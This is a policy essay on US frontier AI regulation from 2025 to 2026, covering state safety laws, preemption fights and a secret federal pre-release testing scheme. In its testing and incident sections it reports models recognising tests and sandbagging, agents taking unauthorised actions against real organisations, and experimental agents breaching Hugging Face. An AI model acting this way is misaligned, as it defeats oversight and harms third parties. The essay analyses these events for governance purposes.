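The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of its 90 or so recommendations are about building AI faster, for example through quicker permits for data centres and fewer federal rules. It also suggested steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws.

The plan included more measures to address dangerous AI than its critics tended to acknowledge. It gave a large role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI, a Commerce Department body called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models by agreement with their developers. The plan also backed research on understanding and controlling AI systems, a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, and a requirement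 that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers with proper screening.

The government could enforce the DNA requirement by withholding grants, but it would have no similar leverage over a developer that declined to let CAISI test its model. The plan also didn't say what should happen if a model did badly in testing.

The same week, AI Now and about 90 other organisations, including labour, consumer and environmental groups, issued a statement calling for a "People's AI Action Plan". They objected that technology and oil lobbyists were writing the rules at the expense of workers, families and the environment. The statement was about whose interests AI policy should serve and did not propose detailed rules for testing models. Groups that wanted such rules were already working on state bills.

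### What California's SB 53 requires

Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, together with the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as both protecting the public and boosting innovation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom also called it a blueprint for other states.

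*SB 53* (2025), reproduced by GovBuddy, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control.

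A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it, covering matters such as its danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and its use of outside evaluators
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and their results
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally
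- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, and publish basic facts about each model, but the law's fines apply only to large ones.

The duty to report on internal use is an advance on the White House commitments, which mostly covered models that companies meant to release. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer therefore might not have to tell the state if its AI agent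 broke into another company's computers.

Employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents get stronger whistleblower protection. A frontier developer can't punish them for warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law if they have reasonable cause to believe there is one. Once an employee shows that the warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also recover her legal fees. An engineer with no safety responsibilities has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of dangers that break no law.

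### SB 53 beside SB 1047

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 "a stricter version" of SB 53, but the two also differ in other ways.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers covered | All developers of such models | Mainly those with revenue above $500 million |
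| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | The developer's own framework |
| Testing before release | Compulsory | As the developer's framework provides, with published summaries |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
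| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Other remedies for the state | Damages and court orders | None in the law itself |

SB 1047 would have let a judge find a developer careless even if it had fully followed its own policy, whereas SB 53 lets a judge consider only whether the company published what it had to, told the truth and kept to its framework. SB 53's maximum fine is also lower, at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million.

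When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to regulating models by size, but SB 53, which he signed, keeps the same computing threshold and adds a test based on the size of the company. In some ways, SB 53 covers a small firm with a dangerous model even less than SB 1047 would have. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and need more legislation. The state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but it can't make them itself.

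### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

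The March 2026 amendments replaced most of the bill with California's definitions and duties. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this the "Sacramento Effect". The ban on unreasonably risky models disappeared, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, which the New York Law Journal (2025) considered modest. For the second time in eighteen months, a governor had stopped a state legislature from imposing an actual safety standard on frontier developers.

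The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds its own requirements. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers must file a statement every two years that identifies their owners and a contact person. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, which can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The final text has no whistleblower section.

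Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring audits. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had tried and failed to get audits into the two earlier laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

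| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks compulsory from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

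In all three states only the attorney general can sue for these fines, so an injured person gains no new claim.

The Illinois audit addresses part of the complaint that companies assess themselves. But the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's transparency rules and its own framework, so a company with a poor framework could still pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so the shadow report's concern about auditors who depend on the industry's goodwill still applies. MultiState notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. California began to address the quality of outside checks in September 2026, when it enacted SB 813, on certifying evaluators, and AB 1405, on registering auditors.

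### A low standard that the state can enforce

The main objection to disclosure laws is that a company can obey them and still be unsafe. The company writes its own framework, and if it weakens the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in SB 53 would have prevented that.

Defenders of SB 53 reply that it makes voluntary commitments legally binding. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that much of the law codifies what large companies already claim to do, and so makes competition fairer. California's legislature gave the same reason, finding that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice but that not all of them were reporting enough. Peter Wildeford had recommended a similar path. The law also eases one cause of the race between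 developers, since a company that publishes its risk assessments no longer competes against large rivals that can legally publish nothing.

It does less about the other cause. The fine is for breaking a promise, so a developer that promises very little is unlikely to be fined. In the game of care and haste, a careless company could avoid the penalty by publishing a framework that allowed haste. Public embarrassment might deter it, but voluntary commitments already relied on that deterrent.

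The first public dispute under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test of such autonomy and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode disagreed after reading the same documents, writing that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

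Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but a company that writes its own obligations shouldn't get the benefit of every doubt about them. The law's exception for good-faith statements protects a developer that sincerely misdescribes its compliance, but it doesn't excuse a failure to comply.

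Three months later, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators, possibly for reasons unrelated to the dispute. If only that less ambitious document counts as the company's framework under SB 53, the state may be unable to fine OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

California's largest case so far arose from a July 2026 attack by experimental OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's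 unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. This may be partly because those older laws let a court order a company to change its conduct, which SB 53 does not. SB 53 could still matter, because a plaintiff can rely on a breach of another statute under California's unfair-competition law.

Private groups tried the same route that month, when Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders rather than money. The law requires private plaintiffs to show first that they lost money or property themselves, which advocacy organisations often struggle to do.

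### Three attempts to override the states

While the states were legislating, Republicans in Congress and the White House tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Supporters of preemption then tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* describes a letter opposing the provision from 36 state attorneys general of both parties, who were particularly worried about risks to children.

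Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put some federal broadband money at risk for states that kept laws the administration considered onerous. Trump argued in the order that 50 sets of rules would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, according to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*.

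An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the threat depended on lawsuits and withheld federal funding. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later, even though, as Government Technology noted, New York could lose broadband funding. The argument about start-ups also barely applies to the frontier laws, because their fines and main duties cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

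On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised and Public Citizen called disgraceful. The framework asked Congress to set a single national policy. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, reviewed it in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). They accept that its aims, such as protecting children, are worthy, but object that it lists the harms AI may do and ignores who causes them. A few companies control the best models, the computing power and the software that connects models to other products, and the framework doesn't make anyone answerable for what those companies decide. Wheeler and Baer conclude that the framework "comes up empty" and want an expert federal agency with enforceable rules.

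Wheeler and Baer are right that there is no overseer, and preemption makes that omission more serious. A set of aspirations does little harm while California can still enforce its own law, but if the aspirations replace that law, nobody is left to enforce anything. Wheeler and Baer want a federal agency, though, so they are not defending the states. They also care much more about concentrated economic power than about loss of control over AI, which they describe as one of the "doomsday scenarios" that have dominated public debate. Their priorities are therefore closer to AI Now's than to those of the safety organisations.

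### The Great American AI Act

A more serious proposal came on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government testing of new models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with four other House members. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, with much the same definition of catastrophic risk as in the state laws, and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also provide for audits, whistleblower protection and a role for CAISI.

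In return, states would lose the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. A California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, however, would lapse for the three years.

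Safety organisations quickly objected to preemption. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules a maximum for state AI law instead of a minimum. His group was already running advertisements against it in Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but he said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts" and thought the draft offered too little to justify overriding the states.

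By Steinhauser's test, the draft compares fairly well with the frontier AI laws that existed in June 2026. A developer that ignored its own framework for 30 days could face a federal penalty of up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the lapse as one violation. The draft would also require audits nationwide, when only Illinois had voted for them. Steinhauser also pointed to state laws on child safety and consumer protection that do more than the draft, but many of those laws regulate the use of AI, which the draft would leave to the states. The line between use and development could be hard to draw, because a state that forbids chatbots to manipulate children may in effect be telling developers how to train them. For such reasons, some safety groups feared that the draft's limits on state law would reach further than the wording suggested.

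Carson's objection is harder to answer because it concerns laws that nobody has written yet. Just over nine months passed between California's first disclosure law and Illinois's audit requirement. A three-year freeze would have lasted about four times as long, and the technology changes faster than the laws do. If the federal standard proved too weak, only Congress could fix it, and Congress had not passed a frontier safety law in the three years since Schumer began his forums. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta similarly warned against giving Congress exclusive authority, citing its past gridlock on AI and data protection. The Springfield Business Journal quotes Illinois Governor JB Pritzker as saying that many in Washington were "captive to special interests".

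### How much of a patchwork there is

One argument for a single federal standard is the number of state bills. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, counted 726 pending in state legislatures in March 2026. They included a Hawaii bill on algorithmic discrimination, a Minnesota bill against using consumers' data to set individual prices, and a New Jersey bill that would make companies run safety tests and report the results. A company that sells one product nationwide might have to comply with many of these, although most bills never become law.

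Bad ideas can also spread from state to state. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the free-market R Street Institute, gives the example of a California law on labelling AI-generated content. Governor Newsom feared the law would threaten users' privacy and asked the legislature to fix it before it took effect, but by then the idea had reached New York, Florida and Virginia. The institute also lists the RAISE Act among the ten worst state AI policies.

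Lawyers disagree about whether the frontier laws form a patchwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described an "emerging patchwork", and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) had earlier called New York's version "another unique state standard". But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found the same core template in all three states, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the result "essentially a national framework". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so a large developer can hardly avoid their laws.

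The second reading fits the texts better. The three laws share their thresholds and most of their definitions, and a company that meets the shortest reporting deadline meets them all. For a business with $500 million in revenue, sending the same incident report to three offices is a small expense. The laws could still diverge, since New York's new office can write its own rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, though it describes them as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

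R Street itself argues that there are several separate patchworks of state rules, including one for algorithmic pricing. State rules differ most in these areas, and smaller companies are most likely to bear the cost there. The Great American AI Act would leave laws on use and deployment alone, so it would do little about these differences and would mainly override laws that are already similar.

Congress could reduce what duplication exists without taking any power from the states. California and New York already let developers meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, once state officials have approved it. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole law if the substitute required equivalent independent audits.

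## Voluntary government testing before release, June to August 2026

On 2 June 2026, two days before members of the House released the Great American AI Act, President Trump issued an executive order setting up a federal testing scheme. It invited AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. By mid-July the government had forced one company to withdraw two models and had cleared another company's launch, although the order gave it no power to do either.

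### What the order says

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks. One was to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

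The second task was to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". A developer could ask whether its model was above the threshold, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The partners are meant to use this early access to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, for example by finding flaws in a bank's software before attackers have the same model. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

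Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that, in the order's text, the 30 days run up to a model's release to the trusted partners. News reports often said they ran up to its public release. The order doesn't specify how long the partners' privileged access lasts, when anyone else may use the model, or what happens if government testers find something alarming.

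Tech Policy Press reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days for review, and Just Security reports that the cut to 30 was critical in calming the industry. The industry's concern was reasonable, because developers release new models every few months and a 90-day review could hold one back until its successor was nearly ready. A bill proposed that autumn would allow 45 days.

The threshold is narrow because it tests only hacking ability, which is one kind of misuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which sorts the risks of frontier AI into misuse, malfunctions such as loss of control, and wider effects such as mass job losses. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might never reach the threshold. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies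 agree to share AI models with US government* describes separate agreements under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, assesses misuse and broader national-security concerns before release, but these are also voluntary.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described the final order as even lighter than the draft. Another article in Just Security argued that the order built "the scaffolding that a workable mandatory regime would need" but required nothing. Both readings can be right, because Congress could later attach a legal duty to the NSA's benchmark.

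### A framework that only some companies have read

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was finished. The next day officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but they did not plan to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but has no provision for classifying the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

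Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state-of-the-art and pose national-security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. Officials from various parts of the administration would review it. The order itself calls for terms on confidentiality, insider threats, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but their wording is secret.

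Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued for it on 1 September. Two weeks later, the group had received 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes screenshots of them. The two sides then reached an agreement about the documents, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found.

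Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its list of the records. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government says disclosing the records could cause "grave damage to national security", and one of the exemptions it claims for the framework protects only properly classified information. These claims are hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August, unless the government has since classified some or all of the document.

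Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identify trusted partners whom the government had cleared to use a model early. The first dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished writing the rules. The government cited a draft of the executive order from May as the record of the scheme's legal authority, and withheld that too. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November, and there was no sign of a release by early December.

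### What testers need, and what the scheme gives them

The scheme partly addresses the complaint that companies test their own products. Its value depends on practical terms, most of which the order does not specify.

| Question | Answer in the order or in press reports |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the version that testers get? | The developer, though officials reportedly asked for one close to launch |
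| How long do they have? | Up to 30 days, with no minimum |
| How deep is their access? | The order doesn't say |
| Are the safeguards switched off? | The order doesn't say |
| Does testing cover earlier use inside the company? | The order doesn't require it |
| Who sees the results? | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
| Can the testers stop a release? | The order gives them no power to |

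The unpublished framework may answer some of these questions better. But if it does, the public can't check.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that officials preferred launch-ready models to early ones. That makes sense if they want to examine what customers will use, because a late round of training can change a model's behaviour. But testing so late leaves little time to fix problems. If a developer has already booked its launch and promised the model to customers, a serious warning in the last month will be much more disruptive than one halfway through training.

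Another drawback of testing a launch-ready model is that its developer has already trained it to refuse dangerous requests. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester learns very little about whether it could have helped. Someone who steals the weights or finds a jailbreak may face no refusal. Testers therefore need the model both with its safeguards, to see whether they hold, and without them, to see what the model can do. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute switched off important cyber-safety filters while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

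The depth of access also matters. A tester with a customer's account can only type requests and read replies. A tester with deeper access can connect the model to hacking tools, train it further on a dangerous task, or read the reasoning it writes before answering. This work takes time to set up. The order's 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered a customer's account for one week would still comply.

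### Why a clean result is weak evidence

A model that breaks into a test network once can break into networks like it, but a failed attempt has several possible explanations, including bad luck. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack in 0.5 percent of attempts. Testers who try the attack 100 times have a 61 percent chance of never seeing it work (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61), while a criminal who tries it 1,000 times has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success.

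As a rule of thumb, if all *n* independent attempts fail, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. A hundred failures are compatible with a success rate of nearly 3 percent. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts, all failures, to lower the limit to 0.1 percent, and a single attempt at some realistic cyberattacks takes a model hours or days.

This calculation also assumes that the testers know how to get the model's best performance. They may not, and outsiders often find better tools and instructions for a model after its release. A model may fail a test only because the testers gave it the wrong tools, and repeating the test with the same tools will not correct that.

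A harder problem is that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that this had become more common, as had models exploiting loopholes in evaluations, and warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. A model might behave well only when it detects a test, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill, which researchers call sandbagging.

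Suppose a model would do something harmful in 2 percent of real tasks. If it could not distinguish tests from real tasks, testers would have a 98 percent chance of seeing the harm at least once in 200 tests. If it recognised 90 percent of the tests and behaved well in those, the rate of harm in testing would fall to 0.2 percent, and testers would have a 67 percent chance of seeing none. Running more tests helps only if they are realistic enough that the model does not recognise them, because its behaviour in tests it recognises does not show how it behaves elsewhere.

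More realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute gave the models in its July tests a live internet connection, and the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The institute reported that October that newer Claude models attacked less when it replayed the scenario, but also said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may behave better, or they may be better at spotting a test, and those results alone don't show which.

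Testing is still useful. A test that finds a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the model has it, and officials who learn of it a month early can warn hospitals and banks. The objection is to treating a test that finds nothing as proof that the model is safe, especially when outsiders cannot see how the testers obtained the result.

### One model from training to release

A hypothetical model shows where the 30 days fall. The dates are invented, but the order of events is typical.

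| Day | What happens | What the government's review can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer starts training | Theft of the weights, or dangerous behaviour during training |
| 100 | Employees start using an early version as a coding agent | Sixty days of work on the company's own systems |
| 160 | The government receives a near-final version | Earlier versions with weaker safeguards |
| 175 | The developer adds a last round of training | The effects of the change, unless testers get the new version and start again |
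| 190 | Trusted partners get the model | What it does with the partners' tools and data |
| 220 | The public gets it | Rare failures that appear only with millions of users |
| 300 | Outsiders build better tools for it | Abilities that nobody could draw out on day 160 |

Safety organisations worry most about the sixty days from day 100. An agent inside an AI company may be able to read the company's code, use its computers and reach the internet, so it could do damage even if no customer ever uses it. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the July breach of Hugging Face to early May, when agents working on tests of an unreleased model began leaving each other notes. A review shortly before that model's release could have come too late to prevent the breach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the same objection to the Romney framework in 2024.

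The reported limits on employees' access would restrict internal use only from day 160, when the model had already been in internal use for two months. The 90-day window in the May draft would have given the government access from day 100 in this example, when internal use began. But officials would have been testing an early version, and would have needed to test the final one as well. Any fixed window has this problem. Testing at several stages of development would avoid it, but would require a much closer relationship between the developer and the state than the order describes.

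### How voluntary the scheme was

The law firm King & Spalding noted that the White House said on social media it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not check every customer's nationality.

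A warning from Amazon reportedly triggered the controls. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and the White House worried that China could use the model. The government worked with Anthropic on the models' security and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

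On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public, saying that the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that these events turned the framework into a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. A single use of export controls was enough to show companies what could happen if they refused a request. *The Many Open Questions*, his October 2026 article in Lawfare, still calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in its full title. It asks which models the arrangement covers, who has access to the framework, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The last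 question matters a good deal to Britain's AI Security Institute.

Conner is persuasive about the pressure on companies but goes too far in saying that the administration was punishing them for not complying with its requests. The framework did not exist on 12 June, so Anthropic can't have refused to join it, and the reported reason for the controls was a security flaw. There is also no direct evidence that OpenAI limited its launch out of fear. But the government had shown that it could take a model off the market overnight, and a developer would have been reckless to ignore that when officials asked it to delay. The scheme was legally voluntary but probably much less so in practice for the largest developers.

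Several safety organisations and senators had proposed licensing. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company can read the criteria, apply, get a decision with reasons and appeal to a court. In June 2026, developers faced the delay of licensing without most of this procedure. Late that month, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that even the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would satisfy it. The framework may have helped since, although two of its main terms reportedly have no clear definition.

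This uncertainty weakens the scheme as a safety measure. In the game of care and haste, a penalty makes care worthwhile because a careful company avoids it. If a company can't tell which precautions will keep its model on the market, it has more reason to build relationships with officials than to spend money on precautions. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

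Export controls are also a clumsy way to regulate dangerous models. They restrict which foreigners may have a product, so they don't obviously fit a model that is dangerous when an American uses it, or one that acts dangerously on its own inside the company that built it. The June controls affected everyone only because Anthropic could not comply more selectively.

### Both sides want to read the rules

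Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable safety standards, called the framework "the rulebook for ensuring they don't endanger the public" and said that it couldn't work if only technology companies knew what was in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants far less regulation, expected a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" to be "more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy. A coalition of left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

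Safety organisations and opponents of regulation want it published for different reasons. Safety organisations can't tell whether the tests are strict enough or whether a company that does badly in them has to change anything, while opponents of regulation can't tell whether the tests are too strict and suspect that officials will favour companies they know. On the day of the order, the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praised it for rejecting compulsory licensing but warned that classified benchmarks could create a "de facto gatekeeping regime" that suited established companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* also warned against "an unofficial system of AI governance".

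Just Security, whose politics are very different, also thought that the largest companies could benefit. These companies helped design the framework, and they and the government choose who gets the best models first. A bank or software company that isn't a trusted partner could spend weeks competing against rivals with a better model. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration secretly making one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but because the list of partners is secret, voters could not find out if it did.

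The exclusion of open models annoys people on both sides too. Some companies that make them told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models because the government seemed to have approved them. For anyone worried about catastrophe, the exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds. Testing before release matters more for open models because no developer can recall one, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening. The government could not have compelled Chinese developers to take part, but it could have invited American ones.

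The administration has good reasons to withhold the test questions and the trusted partners' names. If it published the benchmark, developers could train their models to do well on it, and attackers might learn which abilities the government fears most. It also says the partners' names come from companies' confidential customer lists. But these reasons don't explain why the public can't know which kinds of model the framework covers, who makes the decision, or how a company can challenge it.

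Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Protect Democracy wants rigorous testing of frontier models but does not trust this administration to run it unobserved. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's case and cites the administration's earlier retaliation against AI companies that limited the use of their technology. Representative Lori Trahan wants to move the testing to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

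The alliance would probably end soon after the rules were published. If they turned out to be weak, Americans for Responsible Innovation would ask Congress to strengthen them and make them compulsory, while Thierer would be relieved.

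## The agent incidents and White House accord of September 2026

The government's testing scheme applied to models about to be released, but most of the incidents that alarmed the public in 2026 happened earlier, while developers or outside testers were still evaluating the models. The incidents involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. By the end of September, executives of the companies responsible had signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves.

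### Agents that got out of their tests

In the best-known incident, OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face in July. On 30 July, 15 leaders in AI policy, safety and research called for an independent investigation in a letter. The request was reasonable, because a company that investigates its own breach also decides which logs to publish and whose decisions to examine. California's attorney general began investigating in August, but his job was to find out whether OpenAI had broken the law. AI has no equivalent of American air-crash investigators, who look for causes and leave blame to the courts so that every airline can learn from one airline's accident.

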